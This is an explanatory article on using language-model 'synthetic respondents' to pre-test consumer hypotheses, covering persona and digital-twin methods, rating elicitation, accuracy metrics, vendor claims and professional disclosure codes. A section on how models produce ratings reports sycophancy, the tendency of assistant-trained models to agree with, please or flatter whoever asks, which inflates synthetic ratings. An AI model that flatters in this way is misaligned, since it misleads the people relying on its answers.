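# Synthetic respondents as a pre-test of consumer hypotheses: false confidence, sycophancy and stereotyped answers

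## What is a synthetic respondent, and how does it pre-test a hypothesis?

A synthetic respondent is a large language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) that a researcher has prompted or trained to answer questions as a particular person or type of person would. Companies test product ideas, prices and advertisements on hundreds or thousands of these simulated consumers (a synthetic panel), then analyse the answers as if they came from a survey sample. Social scientists use the same technique, which they call silicon sampling, to study political opinion and behaviour.

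A pre-test is a cheap first test used to decide which hypotheses, products or questionnaires go on to real data collection. Fieldwork is expensive. One survey provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, according to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, an article by a machine-learning researcher. Fieldwork is also getting harder. In MIT Sloan's *Generative AI as a tool for market research*, the economist John Horton complains of plummeting response rates, slow answers and declining quality.

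### Ten ideas, money for two

A firm might have ten ideas for a cleaning product but only enough budget to test two of them on real people. One idea is a tablet that dissolves in a refillable spray bottle. Another is an unscented spray for people with allergies.

The team begins by writing down what it believes as a consumer hypothesis, a claim about how consumers will respond that is specific enough for their answers to contradict it. "Shoppers will rate the tablet at least 3.5 out of 5" is specific enough, whereas "People will like the tablet" is too vague because almost any result would fit it. It helps to write the hypothesis before seeing any data, since a team with ten concepts and thousands of answers can almost always find some group that seems to love one of them.

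The firm then writes personas, which are descriptions of people that the model receives before it answers. One might describe a 43-year-old renter in Ohio with two children, a household income of $60,000 and a habit of buying store-brand cleaner. The firm might write 300 personas, with a mix of ages and incomes that matches its market. It can copy the traits of real people or draw traits at random from the known make-up of a group. Sleegers notes in *AI-generated survey data* that one simulation of the 2020 US presidential vote, which used random draws, needed about 200 synthetic respondents before its estimates stabilized. Estimates that are stable from run to run could still all be wrong, though.

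The software then shows each persona a concept, which consists of a short product description, a price and perhaps a picture. It usually opens a new conversation for each persona so that one persona's answer cannot influence the next. Testing ten concepts on 300 personas produces 3,000 answers.

Respondents usually rate their purchase intent, meaning how likely they say they are to buy, from 1 ("definitely would not buy") to 5 ("definitely would buy"). The model can output a number directly or write a sentence or two that software turns into a rating. The team averages the ratings for each of the ten concepts, checks the averages against its hypotheses and ranks the concepts. The firm tests the top two with real people and drops the other eight.

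### Four kinds of claim

How good the synthetic answers need to be depends on what the hypothesis claims. Some hypotheses concern an average, like the 3.5 for the tablet. Others concern a difference between two versions, a ranking of many, or a difference between groups of consumers. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, write the two-version case as an ordering of averages. For the cleaning firm it would read:

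E[Y | tablet] > E[Y | ready-mixed spray]

Here Y is a person's rating, and E[Y | tablet] is the average rating across the whole population when people see the tablet.

Suppose real shoppers would give the tablet 3.1 and the ready-mixed spray 2.8, and the synthetic panel rates everything 0.6 too high. The panel's averages are then 3.7 and 3.4. The claim that the tablet reaches 3.5 passes when it should fail. The claim that the tablet beats the spray still passes correctly, because the error is the same for both products and cancels. It would not cancel if it favoured one product, for example because the word "refillable" raised the model's ratings more than shoppers' ratings.

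A ranking can stay correct under even more distortion. If the synthetic panel shrinks every gap between concepts by half, the order stays the same. But ten concepts make 45 pairs, some of which will be nearly tied, and a small error can reverse the order within those pairs. This matters to the firm only if it moves a concept across the cut between second and third place.

Claims about groups are harder to test. Testing "The tablet appeals more to people under 35 than to people over 60" requires the model's answers to shift with the persona's age, in the right direction and by roughly the right amount. If the model over-rates the tablet equally for all ages, the error cancels out here too, but a stereotype about young people does not. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated respondents in a Pew Research Center test of synthetic opinion polls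 tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. This error would make a hypothesis about groups look true when the real groups barely differ.

Averages can also hide how divided shoppers are. The unscented spray averages 3 if every shopper rates it 3, or if half rate it 1 and half rate it 5, but in the second case it has a devoted market. Many firms therefore also report the share of people who choose 4 or 5. Both figures depend on the synthetic answers being as spread out as real ones.

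### What a perfect score would mean

Purchase intent is a stand-in for buying, so a synthetic panel could reproduce a human survey exactly and still favour a product that nobody buys. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes this point about a well-known study by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive. The study's "90% of human survey reliability" is based on comparing synthetic answers with people's answers to hypothetical questions, not with actual purchases.

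The word "reliability" in that figure needs explaining. People do not answer the same question the same way twice. Someone who gives the tablet a 4 today may give it a 3 in a fortnight, having forgotten the first answer or run out of cleaner. Test–retest reliability is how closely such repeated measurements agree, and it limits how well any prediction can match them. Researchers therefore often divide a model's accuracy by people's accuracy in repeating themselves:

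relative accuracy = (model's agreement with the person) ÷ (person's agreement with their own earlier answers)

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from earlier work in which simulated individuals reached an accuracy of 72% and a relative accuracy of 88%. Relative accuracy divides the simulation's score by the score people get when they answer again, which these figures imply was about 82%. "88% accurate" and "72% accurate" can therefore describe the same result, so a buyer of synthetic research should ask which one a vendor means. Relative accuracy can also be calculated for whole surveys, where it measures how well a panel tracks average ratings but reveals little about any single respondent.

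### Building the respondent

The cheapest method is the demographic persona. Peng and colleagues used one with 14 traits, including age, sex, region, education, income, religion and political party. The traits often come from a real person. *Your Polls on ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) describes this as a popular method among survey researchers.

But demographics alone may not carry much information. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict individual answers in a Taiwanese election survey. An ordinary statistical model given only five demographic facts about each voter was right 47.0% of the time, compared with 46.6% for always guessing the most common answer. A different statistical model, which also used the voter's answers to 28 other questions, reached 58.3%. None of these comparisons used a language model, so the weak result comes from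 the demographic facts, not the AI. It is hard to see why age and income would reveal more about a person's taste in spray bottles, though cleaning products may differ from politics.

Digital twins are an attempt to supply what demographics leave out. A digital twin is a synthetic respondent built from one real person's earlier answers or interviews. For theirs, Peng and colleagues used a public dataset called Twin-2K-500, whose participants had spent an average of 145 minutes answering more than 500 questions over four sessions. The questions covered personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to money and responses to prices, as well as demographics. For each twin, the researchers pasted one person's complete answers, about 128,000 characters, into the model's prompt and then asked it new questions. The model itself did not change. (The extra material bought little accuracy over the 14 traits,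 though it did help somewhat in telling people apart.)

Developers can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller, specialised set of data, here records of how people answered surveys or behaved in experiments. Hullman and colleagues discuss Centaur, which its developers fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The developers tested it first on participants whose data they had kept out of the training, and then on whole experiments they had kept out. The second test is closer to what the cleaning firm needs, because a new product is missing from the old data.

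Developers can combine these methods. A fine-tuned model still needs a persona, and a persona can include past answers without being a full twin.

### How the model arrives at a rating

A language model estimates which piece of text is likely to come next. Given a persona, a description of the tablet and the words "My rating is", it computes a probability for each possible continuation, perhaps 70% for "4", 20% for "3" and the rest for the other numbers. Software then picks either the most likely continuation or a random one in proportion to the probabilities. The estimates come from patterns in a very large amount of writing, including product reviews, forum arguments and published surveys, so the "4" is not a real shopper's rating. For a product that does not exist yet, the model extrapolates from what people have written about similar ones.

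Those probabilities may be a poor forecast of how real shoppers would divide, so a 70% probability for 4 doesn't necessarily mean that 70% of them would choose it. *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) describes work by Nicole Meister and colleagues that tested this on opinion questions. The model's hidden probabilities did not look much like the spread of human answers. Asking the model to simulate 30 people's answers, or to state the likely spread in words, worked better. Two firms can therefore get different results from the same model and the same personas if they collect the answers differently.

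Developers train models a second time to be helpful assistants, because predicting text does not by itself make a good chatbot. Typically, people or other AI systems judge the model's responses, and training makes the responses they prefer more likely. Lyman et al. (2025) argue that social scientists often overlook how far this process, which they call alignment, shapes a simulation. A real shopper might glance at the tablet and write "no thanks, got one", but a model trained as an assistant is more likely to find something constructive to say. Researchers worry most about one form of this problem, sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with, please or flatter whoever is asking.

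Ku and colleagues compared three openly available models with versions from which they had removed the safety alignment that makes models refuse requests. The effect on survey answers varied greatly between model families, so a persona prompt that produces suitably critical shoppers in one model may not do so in another.

### From a GPT-3 experiment to a $2 billion company

Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many* (2022). They gave GPT-3 (2020) thousands of backstories from real participants in large US surveys and compared its answers with the participants' own. They argued that bias in language models was fine-grained and followed demographic lines, so the right backstory could draw out the opinions of the matching group. They called this property algorithmic fidelity. Most researchers at the time treated such bias as a uniform flaw. Sleegers notes that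 the correlations with real answers on presidential votes ran from 0.90 to 0.94, but the method was meant to match groups, not individuals.

At about the same time, Horton proposed using language models as simulated subjects in economics. He called them "homo silicus", after homo economicus, the idealised rational person of economic theory. Economists could use them, as they use homo economicus, to explore what might happen before running an experiment on people.

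Simile, a Palo Alto startup that grew out of Stanford University research on simulated people, raised $100 million in February 2026, according to its law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026), and another $200 million in July at a valuation of $2 billion. The company began with two-hour interviews of 1,000 people and later added data from a few million more through Gallup and other partners, according to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026). The pharmacy chain CVS used 400,000 of Simile's twins to study why patients don't take their medicine. CVS's investment arm owns shares in Simile, so CVS is not a fully independent reference. Simile charges partly by the number of simulated people. Its accuracy figures of 85% to 99% come from the company itself, as Dina (2026) points out in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*.

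Its rival Aaru raised $80 million in a round led by the venture firm Redpoint. In December 2025, Temkin (2025) reported in *Sources* that the round had a "headline" valuation of $1 billion, at which only some of the investors bought in, and that Aaru's annual recurring revenue was still below $10 million. The valuations thus rest more on hopes than on current sales. Older firms are also entering the field. *Further Funding for Consumer Simulation Platform Aaru* (Thomas, 2025) reports that Aaru has partnerships with the consultancy Accenture and the advertising group Interpublic, and the research company Ipsos promotes synthetic data for testing concepts and products.

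### Screening people's answers, or doing without them

Much of the marketing promotes replacing human respondents altogether. Bartlett, Wiener and Jomaa (2026), explaining Redpoint's investment in Aaru in *A Step Towards Predicting the Future*, present the company as an alternative to surveys, panels and focus groups, and say it did in less than a day what had taken the accounting firm EY six months. A firm that fully replaces human respondents treats the synthetic answer as final. It may check the model against people on an earlier question, but it relies on the model alone for the new one. Hullman and colleagues argue that such a check cannot rule out systematic error on the new question, however well the model did on the earlier one.

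In pre-testing, the firm simulates first and then tests whatever looks promising on real people, an approach that Hullman and colleagues call "simulate-then-validate". Luke Hewitt, a Stanford researcher whom Miller interviewed, would "definitely first simulate" a study on changing attitudes to climate or vaccines. He thinks trust in the model matters less when it only helps to choose the wording or the experimental conditions.

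That is half true for the cleaning firm. If the synthetic panel over-rates the tablet, the human test will expose the mistake, though the firm will have used one of its two slots. But if the panel ranks the best of the ten ideas seventh, no real shopper will see it, and the firm will have no way to learn that it rejected its best idea.

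## What are the arguments for and against screening ideas on synthetic respondents?

Supporters of screening accept the risk of losing a good idea because a firm that can test only two of ten ideas must drop eight anyway. Without a synthetic panel, it usually decides in a meeting which ones to drop.

### Cheap predictions

John Horton treats market research as a way to predict what will happen when a product goes on sale. In his view, companies have always used it to simulate the effects of a decision before making it, and they can now do some of this with AI agents. MIT Sloan gives the example of a pricing experiment that Anthropic ran on Claude Code, its programming tool. News of the experiment spread on social media, developers protested, and the company backed down. Simulating the experiment first might have given the company some warning in private. Horton regards the results of such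 simulations as informal insights for formal research to refine later.

Low cost also lets a firm consider more ideas. The consultancy Bain says that studies with real people can cover only a limited number of prices, features and combinations, leaving teams wishing they had tested more. The cleaning firm could try its tablet at six prices, in four scents and with three slogans. That makes 72 versions, which is far too many for most human studies but not for a synthetic panel. Bain adds that some groups of customers, such as the chief financial officers of a single industry, are too small to survey reliably. It also reports that the retailer Target tries out products and promotions on synthetic audiences before testing them live on its websites.

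Hullman and colleagues describe a similar problem in academic research. A psychologist who suspects that mindfulness exercises make students study more could design the exercise and measure the studying in many ways, only a few of which will show an effect. Researchers often look for those few with small human pilots, whose results are so noisy that many apparent successes are flukes. A model can supply as many answers as the researcher wants, which reduces the noise but does not reduce the model's bias.

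Supporters also point out that human surveys have faults. Bain lists fraud, bots, inattentive participants and people who say one thing and do another. Synthetic panels therefore shouldn't be compared with a perfect instrument. But a model that imitates survey answers will also imitate the gap between what people say and what they do.

Bain supports its case with a back-test, a trial on a question whose answer is already known. A consumer technology company had run a large conjoint study, which measures how much each product feature matters by having people choose between versions of the product. Bain's team built digital twins from the company's records of individual respondents, excluding the study itself, and gave them the same tasks. With Gemini 3.0 as the model and a sample of 1,500, the twins replicated "about 90% of key outcomes". In a second comparison, synthetic answers about GLP-1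 drugs (used for diabetes and weight loss) closely tracked a human survey, with more variation where the questions were ambiguous.

Bain sells this kind of work, so it has a reason to publicise its successes. The 90% also depends on which outcomes it counts as key. One of the results it charts is the average importance of each feature, which can be right even when many individual twins are wrong, because their errors cancel out. The company also had detailed records of its customers and was asking about features that people had already judged. A firm with an unfamiliar product and no such records should expect less accurate results. Bain itself is fairly cautious, and advises using synthetic customers first to narrow the options and saving human research for the questions that matter most.

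### Testing the questionnaire instead of the product

Some uses of a synthetic panel do not need accurate answers. Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, built a tool that looks for faults in a questionnaire before any real person sees it. The tool creates 50 personas, gives them the questions one at a time and records the reasoning the model writes before each answer, then compares how the personas understood each question. The open model GLM-5.2 plays the personas because its reasoning is visible, and Claude Opus 4.8 handles the other steps.

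One draft survey asked how often people had come across online content that AI had created or substantially modified. A persona who knew little about AI answered "Rarely", reasoning that it would be bad at spotting such content, while one who knew a lot about AI answered "Often" because it would notice more. Both answers reflected the ability to recognise AI content as much as the amount of it. Real people in a normal pilot might have given the same answers without revealing the flaw in the question. The suggested correction was to ask about content that respondents *believed* AI had made.

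The personas do not have to be realistic for this to work, because a question with two incompatible readings is a bad question no matter who finds them. Hazra and colleagues compared their tool's critiques with those from human pilots and from a model that reviewed the design without simulating anyone. The tool produced more new critiques, and better ones. Twelve experienced researchers also found it useful on their own studies. These results do not show whether the corrected surveys gave better data. The researcher must also sort through the output, which for the draft survey on AI content came to 71 possible errors and 17 missed opportunities.

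*Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) describes a pilot that depends more on the simulated answers. Before paying for a full survey on disaster preparedness, the researchers wanted to check that each question would produce varied answers and that the planned subgroups would be large enough to analyse. Seven model-based methods predicted 16 answers for each of 189 real respondents from demographics alone. The simulated answers help to improve the questionnaire and never enter the final data. But these checks require a realistic spread of answers, and Hullman and colleagues cite several studies in which models' answers varied less than people's. Researchers could therefore wrongly conclude that everyone agrees on a good question, or underestimate how many people the real survey needs.

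Chris Chapman, a former researcher at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, rejects pre-testing with language models altogether. In a talk reported in Sawtooth Software's *Why Synthetic Survey Data Isn't Real Data* (2026), he argues that random answers are better because they reach every branch of a survey without adding bias. He is right if the aim is to find broken links between questions, but random answers cannot show that two people would understand the same question differently.

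### Collecting associations

Marketers also want to know what a product brings to mind, and a model can suggest possibilities that the team has missed. France and Albinsson (2026) tested this in *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* using projective techniques, which are deliberately vague tasks meant to draw out feelings that direct questions miss. In an earlier study, 173 American students wrote down up to four words or impressions for each of five cities, including Las Vegas and Nashville. They also imagined a friend saying "I heard that you had a terrible time in" one of the cities and completed a reply that began "Yes, I…". They then did a matching task about a great time.

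France and Albinsson gave the same tasks to six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Mistral Medium 3.1. All six are older than today's best models, and the researchers left out some of the strongest models of the time because of cost. The models and the students largely agreed on the broad topics. The models tended to write more than the students, whose answers were the shortest or close to the shortest on every task.

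The students' and the models' answers also varied for different reasons. The students could draw on their own lives, and all but five of the 172 who answered the question properly had visited at least one of the cities. The models' answers became more varied when the researchers told the models to be creative or raised the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Below a temperature of 1.0, OpenAI's models gave almost the same answers every time. At about 1.6 and above, some answers lapsed into odd symbols and fragments of other languages.

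A long list of things shoppers might associate with a dissolving tablet (dishwashers, swimming pools, something a toddler might eat) could be useful to the cleaning firm even if no shopper would phrase them that way. The firm can then ask real people which associations matter. It should not infer much from how often each item appears, because that depends partly on the settings the firm chose.

### No new evidence about consumers

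The basic objection to synthetic panels is that they contain no new observations of consumers. When 300 shoppers rate the tablet, the firm learns something nobody knew before, which it cannot learn from 300 personas. The UK's Market Research Society (MRS) warns in *AI and Synthetic Data in Market Research* (2025) that synthetic data reflects sudden changes in behaviour poorly because it derives from historical patterns. Its examples are travel before and after COVID and changing attitudes to mental health.

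Forecasters routinely predict from old data, so this does not refute Horton. But it does suggest that the predictions will be worst for products unlike any in the record, which are often the ones a firm most needs to test. Few researchers have checked how well models predict in new situations. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with human research subjects, only one of which compared the models' predictions on new scenarios with human predictions.

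Chapman thinks there is no theoretical reason to expect a model to answer as people do, and that on novel questions researchers should presume it wrong. As evidence he cites tests involving Morris on presidential approval, perhaps the most heavily polled subject in the world. One model missed net approval by 30 points. Given the same prompt, two models from the same company put strong disapproval at 60% and 19%. If models do this badly on a familiar subject, Chapman argues, they will not do better on a new product. The comparison is a little unfair, because approval moves with the news and people's feelings about scrubbing a bath probably do not. Still, so large a gap between two models from one company should worry anyone who plans to rely on just one. (Sawtooth Software sells survey tools, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, just as Bain has in the opposite one.)

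Chapman also says that if models could reliably predict preferences, their owners would be getting rich on the stock market instead of selling access to them. That standard is too strict for a pre-test, which only has to predict better than a product team's guess. Getting rich on stocks is harder because share prices already reflect the forecasts of many skilled investors.

Chapman argues that shoppers have no fixed opinion of the tablet, no "true score" of perhaps 3.1, for a survey to measure. He says people construct an answer when someone asks, and it depends on the wording, their mood and why they agreed to take part. There is therefore no stored opinion for a model to recover.

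But an answer can be predictable even if people make it up on the spot. People often give the same answer when asked again, so they must construct answers in fairly regular ways, which a model can learn. The objection is stronger when the answer depends on experiencing the product, such as how the tablet smells or how annoying the bottle is to refill. It also applies to human surveys, since a rating made up on the spot is weak evidence of what shoppers will buy.

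### Validate first or simulate first

How much these objections matter depends on how the firm uses the answers. Hullman and colleagues, using terms from Kozlowski and Evans, contrast simulate-then-validate, where human tests follow the simulation, with validate-then-simulate, where a researcher shows that a model matches people on some questions and then trusts it on others. A firm that ran a back-test like Bain's and then chose what to launch from the twins' answers alone would be following the second approach.

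Validate-then-simulate is hard to justify. Drawing on work by Ludwig and colleagues, Hullman and colleagues describe two conditions that together would make it safe. One is that the model was not trained on the relevant questions, because a model that has memorized the answers will perform better on the validation test than on new questions. Buyers usually cannot check this, since the developers of the largest commercial models do not typically publish their training data.

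The other condition is that the model's errors must not distort the particular quantity the firm wants to know. Even small errors that average out to zero can do this. Suppose half the cleaning firm's panel is under 35 and half is over 60, and the firm wants to know how much more the younger group likes the tablet:

synthetic gap = true gap + (average error for under-35s − average error for over-60s)

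Say the true gap is 0.1, and the model rates the tablet 0.2 too high for the young and 0.2 too low for the old. The average error across the panel is zero, but the synthetic gap is 0.5, five times the real one. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, yet an estimate based on them was off by roughly 30%. The 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, contained it only about 40% of the time. So a high overall accuracy score does not make every comparison safe. And a researcher who could be sure that the errors were harmless on a new question would no longer need the simulation. (Statistical calibration, which corrects synthetic answers with a sample of human ones, avoids this trap.)

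Simulate-then-validate depends much less on the model. If the tablet passes the screen, real shoppers will see it and form their own answers, and the panel's 3.7 will no longer matter. The objections about missing observations and true scores are therefore much weaker for ideas that pass, but they remain as strong for the eight that are screened out.

Hullman and colleagues think this strategy carries less risk but may not save much effort. Many effects in social science are small, and most hypotheses that researchers might test are false, so even a slight bias can fill the shortlist with false hypotheses. Models also tend to exaggerate effects. Some researchers therefore suggest using only the model's ranking of ideas and ignoring the size of the differences. But small errors can reorder ideas that are nearly tied, which makes the ranking less precise than it looks. Hullman and colleagues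 propose that labs publish how they used simulations alongside the human results, so that others can measure how precise the rankings are in each field.

### Ideas that nobody tests

The damage from wrong rejections depends on how the firm would otherwise choose. If it picked two of its ten ideas at random, the best one would have a 20% chance of reaching real shoppers. A synthetic panel that puts the best idea in its top two half the time would do much better than that, even though it would reject the best idea in the other half of screenings. But if the product team's own judgment would have picked the best idea 60% of the time, the firm would lose that idea more often by using the panel.

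Firms rarely know either number, because finding out means testing ideas they have rejected. A firm could add a randomly chosen reject to the human test along with the favourites. This uses part of the budget, and a single reject proves little, but after enough rounds the firm would have some idea of how often its panel rejects good ideas.

Consistent errors are worse than random ones. If a model consistently underrates ideas unlike anything on the market, every round of screening will remove them. The human tests will never reveal this, because they will include only the familiar ideas that got through. Hullman and colleagues mention a related danger that Messeri and Crockett call an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis but are exploring a narrower set. Considering 72 versions of a tablet instead of two is an advantage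 only if the panel doesn't consistently underrate the unusual ones.

The firm also has to carry out the second step, the human test. A synthetic panel can return thousands of ratings, with charts and quotations, before that test has begun. The human test costs far more and may only confirm what the team already believes, so a team nearing its launch date can easily decide that the synthetic results are convincing enough. The firm then returns to validate-then-simulate, possibly without any validation. This is an argument about incentives, not a measured effect, but synthetic results already reach the public with no human stage behind them. The polling site 50+1 (2026) describes a published "poll" with a note at the bottom saying that Aaru had questioned AI agents, not people.

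### What professional codes require

Professional bodies have responded mainly with rules on disclosure. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) amended its code in June 2026. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) defines respondents as human beings. Under it, researchers should not use the words "poll" and "survey" for AI-created data. They must state whether a sample is AI-generated or mixed, explain how they generated the responses, give the number of human responses and acknowledge the limitations of their AI tools. These duties apply whether they release the results publicly or to a client.

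AAPOR also asks researchers at which steps they validated the AI's output, but lets them answer that this is unknown. A researcher could therefore satisfy the disclosure rules without any evidence that the synthetic answers were accurate, though the code separately forbids knowingly implying more confidence than the methods warrant. The code does not give advice on best practice, but AAPOR's task force report, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (2026), proposes principles for evaluation and human oversight. AAPOR may revise the code sooner than before, because it has dropped the fixed five-year review cycle (AAPOR, 2026).

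The main international code for market research comes from the International Chamber of Commerce and ESOMAR, a worldwide association of researchers. More than 60 associations recognise it, and India's market research society adopted the latest version from April 2026, according to Marketing Mind. ICC/ESOMAR (2025) requires researchers to tell clients when they use synthetic data or personas, to state the extent of human oversight and to provide enough technical information for clients to judge the results. The rule for published findings is looser, requiring researchers and clients to disclose AI or synthetic data only if it played a "significant role", which the code does not define.

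The British rules are stricter in some respects. Under MRS's *Guidance on Using AI and Related Technologies* (2023), researchers need the client's consent before they create synthetic data, and must keep records of how they did it, including the prompts. They must also be able to show that conclusions they reach with AI are valid, although MRS does not specify how. MRS is now revising its broader Code of Conduct and plans to start consulting members in late 2026 or early 2027 (Harding and Corney, 2026, *Research Policy & Standards Webinar*).

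In the United States, the Insights Association applies its existing code to synthetic respondents. Courtright, a member of the association's standards committee, explains in *Code in Action* that reports should make clear whether findings come from people, synthetic participants or both, and should not present synthetic answers as equivalent to human ones without appropriate validation. Courtright adds that people who once answered a survey may not expect a company to use their answers to build simulated respondents, known as digital twins. Researchers should explain such uses when they ask for consent, and think carefully before using older data from people who never agreed to them.

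None of these texts sets a minimum accuracy or requires a human test after a synthetic one. It is also unclear how far they cover pre-tests. AAPOR's rule on disclosing AI covers the collection and processing of data, and the ICC/ESOMAR rule for published findings covers sampling, deployment, analysis and interpretation. Neither mentions choosing which ideas to test. If the cleaning firm published only its human test of the two finalists, its report could describe in full how real shoppers rated them and leave out that a model had rejected the other eight products.

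## How well do synthetic respondents match real consumers on products, prices and designs?

No professional code sets a minimum accuracy for synthetic panels, so a firm considering one has to judge from published comparisons with real people. Nearly all of these compare synthetic answers with what people say they would buy, and only a few use records of what people bought.

The "90% of human survey reliability" claim comes from the best-known comparison, *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025). (A Likert rating is an answer on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5.) Maier, Rismal and colleagues tried to reproduce 57 consumer surveys with language models. Seven of the nine authors work at PyMC Labs, the consultancy that developed the method, and the other two work at Colgate-Palmolive.

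### 57 products and three ways of asking

In each survey, 150 to 400 Americans saw a slide describing one hypothetical personal-care product, often with a picture, and rated how likely they were to buy it. In total, 9,300 people took part.

The researchers created a synthetic respondent for each of these people by giving the model whatever they knew of the person's age, gender, location, income and ethnicity. They then showed it the same slide and asked how likely it was to buy the product. They used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now well behind the best available models. They had also tried OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the most consistent responses.

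In the simplest method, direct rating, the model replied with a single number. The models usually answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5, whereas most people answered 4 or 5. When the researchers nudged the models towards the top of the scale, the spread of answers became slightly more realistic, but the models got worse at telling popular products from unpopular ones.

In the second method, a follow-up rating, the synthetic respondent first wrote a short free-text reply. A fresh copy of the same model, told to act as a rating expert, then turned the reply into a number.

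The third method, semantic similarity rating, starts from the same written reply but converts it into a probability for each of the five ratings. The researchers did this because a reply like "I'd probably buy it" could reasonably count as a 4 or a 5, and a single number hides that ambiguity.

### From a sentence to a rating

Suppose a synthetic shopper writes about the cleaning firm's tablet, "I might try it, but only if it cleans as well as my usual spray."

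An embedding model, separate from the model that wrote the reply, converts the sentence into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the sentence's meaning. One can picture an embedding as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, where arrows for sentences with similar meanings tend to point in similar directions. The embedding model also converts five anchor statements, which the researchers wrote beforehand to represent the ratings from 1 to 5.

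The software then measures how closely the reply's arrow lines up with each anchor's:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two embeddings, a · b is what you get by multiplying their matching numbers and adding up the results, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. A value of 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. With invented numbers, the rest of the calculation might go like this:

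| Rating | Anchor statement | Cosine similarity | Minus the lowest | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I definitely wouldn't buy this. | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 2 | I probably wouldn't buy this. | 0.55 | 0.03 | 10% |
| 3 | I'm not sure if I'd buy this. | 0.61 | 0.09 | 30% |
| 4 | I'd probably buy this. | 0.64 | 0.12 | 40% |
| 5 | I'd definitely buy this. | 0.58 | 0.06 | 20% |

Each probability is the number in the fourth column divided by that column's total, 0.30. The shopper's average rating is therefore 3.7, with a 60% chance of a 4 or a 5. The subtraction is necessary because sentences about buying things get fairly similar embeddings, even when they have opposite meanings. Without the subtraction, every rating here would get a probability between 18% and 22%.

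The subtraction also gives one rating a probability of zero every time. Maier and colleagues reduced this effect by averaging the results from six sets of anchors.

This method itself creates some of the spread in the answers. If 300 synthetic shoppers all wrote the sentence above, the results would still show 10% choosing 2, 30% choosing 3, and so on. A realistic-looking spread is therefore not evidence that synthetic shoppers differ from one another as real ones do.

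The wording of the anchors also affects the results. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) tested the conversion step on 69 short texts and found that anchors in everyday language beat formal ones by 29 percentage points. Semantic similarity rating gave exactly the right number for 65% to 77% of the texts, compared with 87% when Claude rated them and 83% when GPT-4o did. Maier and colleagues adjusted their anchors by hand to suit the 57 surveys and acknowledge that nobody knows how well the same anchors would work on other surveys. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) describes a stricter approach, using six locked sets of anchors to test sunscreen concepts.

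### What the 90% measures

To measure how well the synthetic panels reproduced differences between products, Maier and colleagues averaged each product's ratings from people and from the model, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of averages. For GPT-4o with semantic similarity rating, the correlation was 0.72, where 1 means the averages rise and fall together perfectly.

A second group of people would not have reached 1 either. The products' average ratings were all close to 4.0, so chance differences in who took part could easily change their order. To estimate this effect, the researchers randomly split the participants in each survey into two halves and correlated the products' averages in one half with those in the other. They did this 2,000 times. They then defined correlation attainment:

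correlation attainment = (average correlation between synthetic and human panels) ÷ (average correlation between two human panels)

For GPT-4o this came to 90.2%. Together with the correlation of 0.72, it implies that two human panels correlated at roughly 0.8.

If the averages follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.72 means that the synthetic panel and the human panel agree on which of two randomly chosen products is better about 76% of the time. Two human panels would agree about 80% of the time, and a coin toss would match either panel 50% of the time. The synthetic panel therefore did nearly as well as a second human panel would, but mostly because two human panels of this size often disagree with each other.

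The 90% figure is easy to misreport. Popular AI points out that it is not the share of customers whose answers the model guessed correctly. The study's abstract is also a little misleading when it refers to "human test–retest reliability", because the study compared different people and nobody took the test twice.

A synthetic panel could score higher than the correlation between two human panels, which Maier and colleagues call the theoretical maximum, because both human panels contain random error. If the human panels correlate at 0.8, a synthetic panel that matched every product's true average would correlate with either of them at the square root of 0.8, or about 0.89. GPT-4o's 0.72 is about 81% of that maximum.

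The method of asking also affected the ranking less than the headline suggests. The table shows some of the study's results. The last column, distribution similarity, measures how closely the spread of synthetic ratings matches that of human ratings, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Model and method | Product shown as | Correlation | Correlation attainment | Distribution similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
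| GPT-4o, direct rating | Image | 0.66 | 81.7% | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o, direct rating | Text | 0.72 | 89.6% | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o, semantic similarity | Image | 0.72 | 90.2% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o, semantic similarity | Text | 0.68 | 82.5% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, direct rating | Text | 0.54 | 67.5% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, semantic similarity | Image | 0.72 | 90.6% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, semantic similarity, no demographics | Image | 0.14 | 15.5% | 0.91 |

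When GPT-4o read a text description and replied with only a number, it ranked the products almost exactly as well as the best-known version of semantic similarity rating. The main advantage of semantic similarity rating was a more realistic spread of answers. When the researchers asked how relevant each product was, instead of how likely people were to buy it, the follow-up rating ranked the products better (91% against 82%).

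Across the versions that included demographics, correlation attainment ranged from about 68% to 92%. The differences follow no obvious rule, since text helped GPT-4o's direct ratings but hurt Gemini's. A firm without its own human data could not tell whether it had picked one of the better versions.

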